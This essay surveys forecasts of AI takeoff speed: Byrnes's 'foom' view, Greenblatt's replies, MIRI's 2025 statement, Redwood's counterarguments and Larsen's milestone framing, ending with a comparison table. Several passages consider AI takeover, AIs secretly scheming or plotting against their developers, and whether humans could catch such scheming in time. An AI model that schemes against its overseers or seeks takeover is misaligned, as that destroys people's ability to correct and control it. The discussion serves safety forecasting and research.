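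Proponents of the "slow" view also expect AI to improve AI in a self-reinforcing loop, but only once machines do the physical production too. They think this would take longer, and that people would see physical signs of it before AI could do all of science. They still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years.

According to Cotra, most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction hold a third view, far from both of these, and expect no takeoff. They think AI might make research modestly faster, or merely keep it from slowing down. Some of them see AGI as the next invention that keeps the richest economies growing at 2% a year, or perhaps adds half a percentage point.

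The differences matter most for whoever is ahead. A country with a six-month lead in AI would be a year ahead in weapons if AI produces two years of technological progress each year, and two centuries ahead if it produces 400. Cotra thinks a lead that large would probably let the first country to develop AGI impose its will on the others.

Her fast and slow views therefore differ on speed even with the same starting date. She admits that the shared date is artificial, because people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect it to begin later. But AI's abilities grow smoothly even on her fast view, so the comparison leaves out people who expect a sudden jump.

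### A new algorithm that needs little computing power

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a jump in capability. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends a version of the old "foom" scenario, in which a small team with few chips builds a system that goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead picture language models improving smoothly until they are superintelligent. He thinks superintelligence will eventually come from a different kind of learning algorithm, and that language models will never reach it.

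Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, its outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. Like Yudkowsky, he also stresses how little evolution changed between chimpanzees and humans, even though humans went on to build rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

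An AI built on this core wouldn't need separate development for every job. People can learn to use a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, and Byrnes expects the AI to learn robotics or industrial design in the same way. This would remove much of the delay between inventing an AI and fitting it into people's work.

He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train such an AI from scratch, and that it might reach adult human level in a couple of weeks. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in AI 2027.

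Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on AI improving itself, because he expects intelligence to be easy to improve. He refers to a formula of Bostrom's, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the remaining work takes 20 person-years, 100 people can finish it in about ten weeks. If it takes two million person-years, the same people need 20,000 years, so takeoff can be fast only if a huge number of AIs join the research. AI 2027 forecasts such an enormous rise in effort.

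He also thinks that Yudkowsky has overemphasized self-improvement. Byrnes argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too, and the critical step will be over. If he is right, estimates of the returns to research effort are of little use for predicting how sudden takeoff will be, because they describe a different kind of AI and a later stage.

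Byrnes expects the new AI to look useless for most of its development. Language models learn by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his opinion, limits how far they can go beyond existing human knowledge. The new AI would learn from scratch, without imitation to make it useful early. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any person takes little more. He also expects the new AI to attract little attention until it can do something that language models can't, and by then its developers will have solved most of the hard problems.

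Byrnes therefore expects AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less, and perhaps within a week if a single training run covers the whole distance. The developers might never sell earlier versions, because the developers would need little investment and could spend their time improving the system instead. The world would have more chips and better language models by then, but would otherwise look much like today's. Byrnes thinks this is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he isn't confident about the date.

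Gradualists object that somebody would already have found an algorithm this good. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, but the suitcase is a weak comparison because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year trying to improve it. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is better because many capable people have searched for a proof, and it could still turn out to be short and elegant. The comparison shows that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but not that there is one to find in AI.

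Byrnes also considers a Christiano-style objection that computers are fast and easy to copy, and that these advantages could make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level, which would spread the progress out. He replies that this would require something to hold the AI back for a long time without stopping it from being impressive, and he can't see what that would be.

### Greenblatt's reply

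Greenblatt replies in a comment on *Foom and Doom 1* that a new kind of AI would probably work first with an enormous amount of computing power. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI R&D.

For example, suppose the new algorithm becomes ten times as efficient every year. A company with 10,000 times as many chips as a hobbyist could then train any given system four years earlier, so the world would have years of experience with it before hobbyists could train their own. But if one discovery provides nearly all the efficiency at once, the company has no such head start. Byrnes expects something close to this.

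Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to a version of the foom scenario in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (Nvidia chips for data centres) takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The estimate excludes cases where the other groups deliberately hold back for a long time. Greenblatt said he might go slightly higher out of deference to people who think the scenario is more likely.

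Byrnes and Greenblatt are closer than the 3% makes them look. Byrnes allows up to two years for takeoff, so one lasting three months would fit his forecast but not Greenblatt's definition. Greenblatt also gave higher odds to less extreme jumps. He put about 10% on a sudden advance, worth at least two years of AI progress, happening before AI R&D is fully automated, and about 20% on one happening before AI becomes wildly superhuman. Two years of progress might equal a 400-fold increase in effective compute. He thinks more chips, more research and automation all make such an advance more likely.

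His higher figure allows for a mixed future, in which language models gradually take over AI research and then discover the new algorithm. Byrnes doubts they will, but says he isn't sure it would matter, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. That future would fit the gradualists' account of the years before full automation and Byrnes's account of the months after it.

Greenblatt also described a way for AI to pass through the human range quickly without any new algorithm. He estimated that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves language models by about one standard deviation of human performance. If the gain rose to four standard deviations, a single tenfold increase would take an AI from the human average to a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. He thought this would take months, or possibly weeks, but not days.

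He thinks the investment boom favours gradualism by about two to one, because gradualists predicted that AI would attract massive investment before it became superhuman, while the foom scenario implies almost nothing about investment. By that estimate, someone who had been 90% sure of foom should now be about 82% sure, so the boom alone shouldn't change many minds. Greenblatt himself left a 35% chance that, even if AGI came before 2035, something other than scaled-up language models would lead to it.

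Another commenter expected a new kind of AI to improve gradually but to become useful quite suddenly. If a person has to check everything an AI produces, better work from the AI saves little of the checker's time. Once the AI is reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work, the time spent checking disappears almost at once. The technology would then develop as gradualists expect, but employers might see something closer to a jump in usefulness.

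In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Liron asked Byrnes in early 2026 whether language models had improved more than he expected. Byrnes said he had never held a strong view but would probably have been surprised by their progress. He no longer predicts that they will "plateau", because they may keep improving in some ways, as chess programs do. He still thinks they will never match the brain in other ways, especially on work unlike anything in their training data.

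This is harder to test than a plateau, because people can always say that a task resembled the training data more than it seemed to. In 2025, Byrnes offered a clearer test of whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. He expected that language models would never pass it.

### MIRI's position in 2025

*The Problem*, published on LessWrong in 2025, gives the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any person within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, but do not say how quickly.

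The statement's main example of a short stay at human level is Go. Within about a year, programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. In three days, a later program, AlphaGo Zero, went from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any human.

MIRI also points to physical differences between computers and brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. Engineers can also redesign an AI after deploying it, and an AI could redesign itself, which is the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

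Go is an unusually favourable example because its results are easy to check. Language models have been useful to researchers for years without replacing them. This is compatible with MIRI's view, since MIRI expects weak AIs to combine subhuman and superhuman skills. But that mix of skills also makes the prediction of "little time at human level" hard to check, because an AI may pass the human level in one skill years before another.

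MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively soon. One of its reasons is that many problems in giving a superintelligence the right goals don't appear in weaker, safer systems, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try", with little time to learn from mistakes.

### Whether the danger depends on the speed

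Buck Shlegeris and Greenblatt, both of Redwood Research, thought this argument assumed a very fast takeoff without saying so. In the discussion under MIRI's statement, Shlegeris objected to using Go to suggest that AI spends almost no time at human level. He argued that if AIs roughly as good as people at software engineering and research exist for several years before superintelligence, everyone will be able to see that AI matters. In that time, researchers could study the AIs' misbehaviour and use them, under close supervision, to work on safety. He still thought an AI takeover was about 35% likely.

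Someone replying for MIRI asked whether a three-year window of near-human AI would change the conclusion. Redwood's side answered that it would make takeover about three times less likely. One of the statement's editors thought people who plan to use such a window are too confident about what it will look like. The editor also thought their hopeful scenarios, such as weakly superhuman AIs solving the safety problem, were likely to fail together, so having many of them gave less protection than it appeared to.

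Greenblatt thought things could go well without anything exotic. He gave about a 60% chance that AIs would not secretly scheme against their developers until somewhat after they outperformed top experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this would happen and that people would then successfully hand safety research to the AIs.

Even a short window might allow a lot of safety work, according to rough figures from a related discussion. Suppose that when people hand over the research, a company's AIs provide three million years of labour per year, think 50 times as fast as people, and spend a fifth of their time on safety. In two months, they would do as much safety work as more than 10,000 top experts could do in about eight years. In two weeks, they would do what those experts could do in less than two years. The estimate is very uncertain, and the AIs would have little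 computing power for experiments, but it helps explain why people who accept a very fast takeoff still care whether it takes weeks or months.

The editor was about 70% confident that most of the statement's points would also hold in a slow takeoff. Shlegeris thought the statement should discuss the slow case anyway. He argued that if someone expects an invasion of the United States on either the east or the west coast, describing only the east coast invasion would be misleading, even if the recommended defence is the same for both. The editor replied, using the same analogy, that it wasn't clear the west coast would be any better, and that the intended readers didn't know any geography.

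Yudkowsky denied that gradual progress removes the first critical try. He compared a superintelligence to a dragon that people raise in their city. However much they learn while it is small, one day it will be strong enough to burn the city down, and they will find out whether those lessons apply to a full-grown dragon. He argued that it doesn't help if the dragon takes ten years to grow instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

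Shlegeris agreed that some risk would always remain, but he didn't agree that the lessons would probably fail, since a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. He thought the result depended on the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people and the level at which they could succeed. If AIs start plotting while they are still weak, researchers can catch them and test remedies. If they don't start until long after they surpass people, very capable AIs can help with safety before then. The main danger is that the two levels are close together or that AI passes both quickly.

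This makes speed relevant again, though in a different way from Christiano's argument. Yudkowsky could accept a ten-year takeoff and still expect disaster if he thinks lessons from weak systems won't carry over to strong ones, while Shlegeris could accept a fairly quick takeoff and be more hopeful. They also disagree about whether those lessons carry over, which better forecasts of the date or growth rate wouldn't settle.

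A separate discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book challenged the idea that there would be a single critical system. One participant imagined parents having genetically enhanced children, with each generation enhanced further. Enhanced people would gradually take over companies and governments, but nobody could name the moment when someone built "the superhuman". Likewise, AIs might take control in many stages, and people could correct mistakes along the way.

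A reply pointed out that even in a gradual transfer, people may lose the ability to reverse it long before AI formally takes control. Slow change allows corrections only if people notice what is wrong and can still agree to stop. Another participant argued that a jump was still possible. If companies built enormous data centres for language models, progress stalled, and someone then worked out the brain's algorithm, they could run it immediately on existing hardware, and abilities would leap. Greenblatt expected large clusters to reveal weak versions of a new AI early, but in this scenario the clusters are built before the discovery.

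### Growth before an early explosion

Discontinuity theorists can also use Christiano's own test against gradualists. In 2025, a LessWrong commenter noted that world output had not doubled in four years and that AI had no discernible effect on it. By Christiano's definition, takeoff hadn't started, so nobody could yet have observed that it was slow.

Another participant answered that takeoff had begun, but not in the form people used to imagine, when they measured it from AGI to superintelligence as if AI would acquire all human abilities at about the same time. Instead, current AIs are better than most people at some things and worse at others, and they already help with programming and mathematics. The first commenter replied that Christiano had mostly forecast the extent to which weaker AI would transform society first, and that this transformation clearly hadn't happened yet. If takeoff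 has begun, or will come as early as AI 2027 suggests, Christiano would call it fast, but the commenter didn't think it had begun or expect it that soon.

The arithmetic supports this argument. If output first doubles within a single year in 2030, takeoff counts as slow only if output also doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If it grew by about 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. Few people who expect an explosion before 2030 predict this. For instance, one commenter on Raemon's 2024 post did not expect 25% growth before very superhuman AI if timelines were short and software drove the explosion.

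Christiano had seen the problem when he raised his odds of a fast takeoff to nearly even. But it counts only against a forecast about the economy. It doesn't support Byrnes's view, because language models have improved version by version, as gradualists expected. In Davidson's terms, an early explosion could combine a gradual capabilities takeoff with a sudden impact takeoff.

Gradualists who now expect full automation by 2030 have given up one of the original reasons for calm, which was that economic change would warn governments in time. Without that warning, someone outside an AI company may see little difference between this future and the one Yudkowsky described, at least until it is well under way. People inside the company would see a large difference because they would have earlier systems to study.

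### Gaps between milestones

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, would rather stop talking about takeoff speeds. In 2026 he called "fast" and "slow" takeoff unclear concepts and Christiano's test arbitrary, since he saw no reason to treat worlds that pass it as a separate group. He also thought the terms carry undefended assumptions, such as that a slow takeoff means people will have recognized the danger, or that it makes AI easier to control.

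Larsen wants forecasters to say when they expect a milestone, or how much time they expect between two milestones. His milestones are the automation of coding, of all AI research and of nearly the whole economy, followed by a thousandfold increase in the energy people produce on Earth. This would have prevented some of the confusion between the camps. When two people both say "fast", one may mean a year from automated coding to automated research, and the other a week from automated research to superintelligence.

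One reply accepted that "fast" and "slow" are bad names but defended the underlying distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress, which has been one of the main disagreements in AI safety for about ten years. The commenter worried that a focus on milestone dates would replace arguments about how AI develops with shallow forecasting.

Two forecasts with the same milestone dates can imply different deadlines for safety work. Suppose both put full automation of AI R&D in January 2030 and superintelligence in January 2031. In the first, AI improves by a similar proportion every month. In the second, it hardly improves for eleven months, and then one discovery produces superintelligence. Under the first forecast, researchers can test a safety method in November 2030 on a system fairly close to the final one. Under the second, they would learn much less from a November test, because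 the system would still be far from the final one. Someone preparing for the second would therefore need to finish the safety work much earlier.

Smoothness alone isn't enough either, because a smooth takeoff can still be short and come late. The commenter on Raemon's post described a world where AI improves smoothly with computing power, and the first AI to transform the economy needs a third as much computing power as superintelligence. Developers might get from the first to the second in a year, even if both are decades away. Larsen's gaps between milestones describe a takeoff's length well, but they work best alongside a separate forecast of how evenly AI improves.

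The table compares positions on four questions. Some forecasters gave a date for superintelligence or for the automation of all cognitive work rather than for automated AI research, so their entries include the milestone they used.

| Position | Date of full automation | Change before it | Speed after it | Sudden jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year (November 2026) | Weaker AI already has large effects, though perhaps no four-year doubling of output | Doublings of twelve, six and three months | Under 10% for an extreme one |
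| Davidson (2023) | All cognitive work by 2043 (median) | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Superintelligence probably within a year | About 6% near human level |
| Greenblatt | AI R&D around 2030 or 2031 | AI automates large parts of AI R&D on big clusters | Four or five years of progress in one | About 10% before full automation, 20% before wildly superhuman AI |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Around 2040 (Erdil's median in 2026) | AI spreads widely through the economy, with many more chips and power stations | Output doubles every year or two | Not expected |
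| Byrnes | Superintelligence in 5 to 25 years (2025) | Better language models, but a world much like today's | Two years or less from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | Yes, from a new learning algorithm |
| MIRI | AI beyond any person possibly within two years, probably within twenty (2025) | Little time at human level | Superintelligence soon after human-level generality, with no figure given | Likely to pass human level quickly, though Yudkowsky also expects disaster from gradual progress |
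| Sceptics, as Planned Obsolescence describes them | Often within ten years, for what they call AGI | Little | Research slightly faster, or no faster | No takeoff at all |
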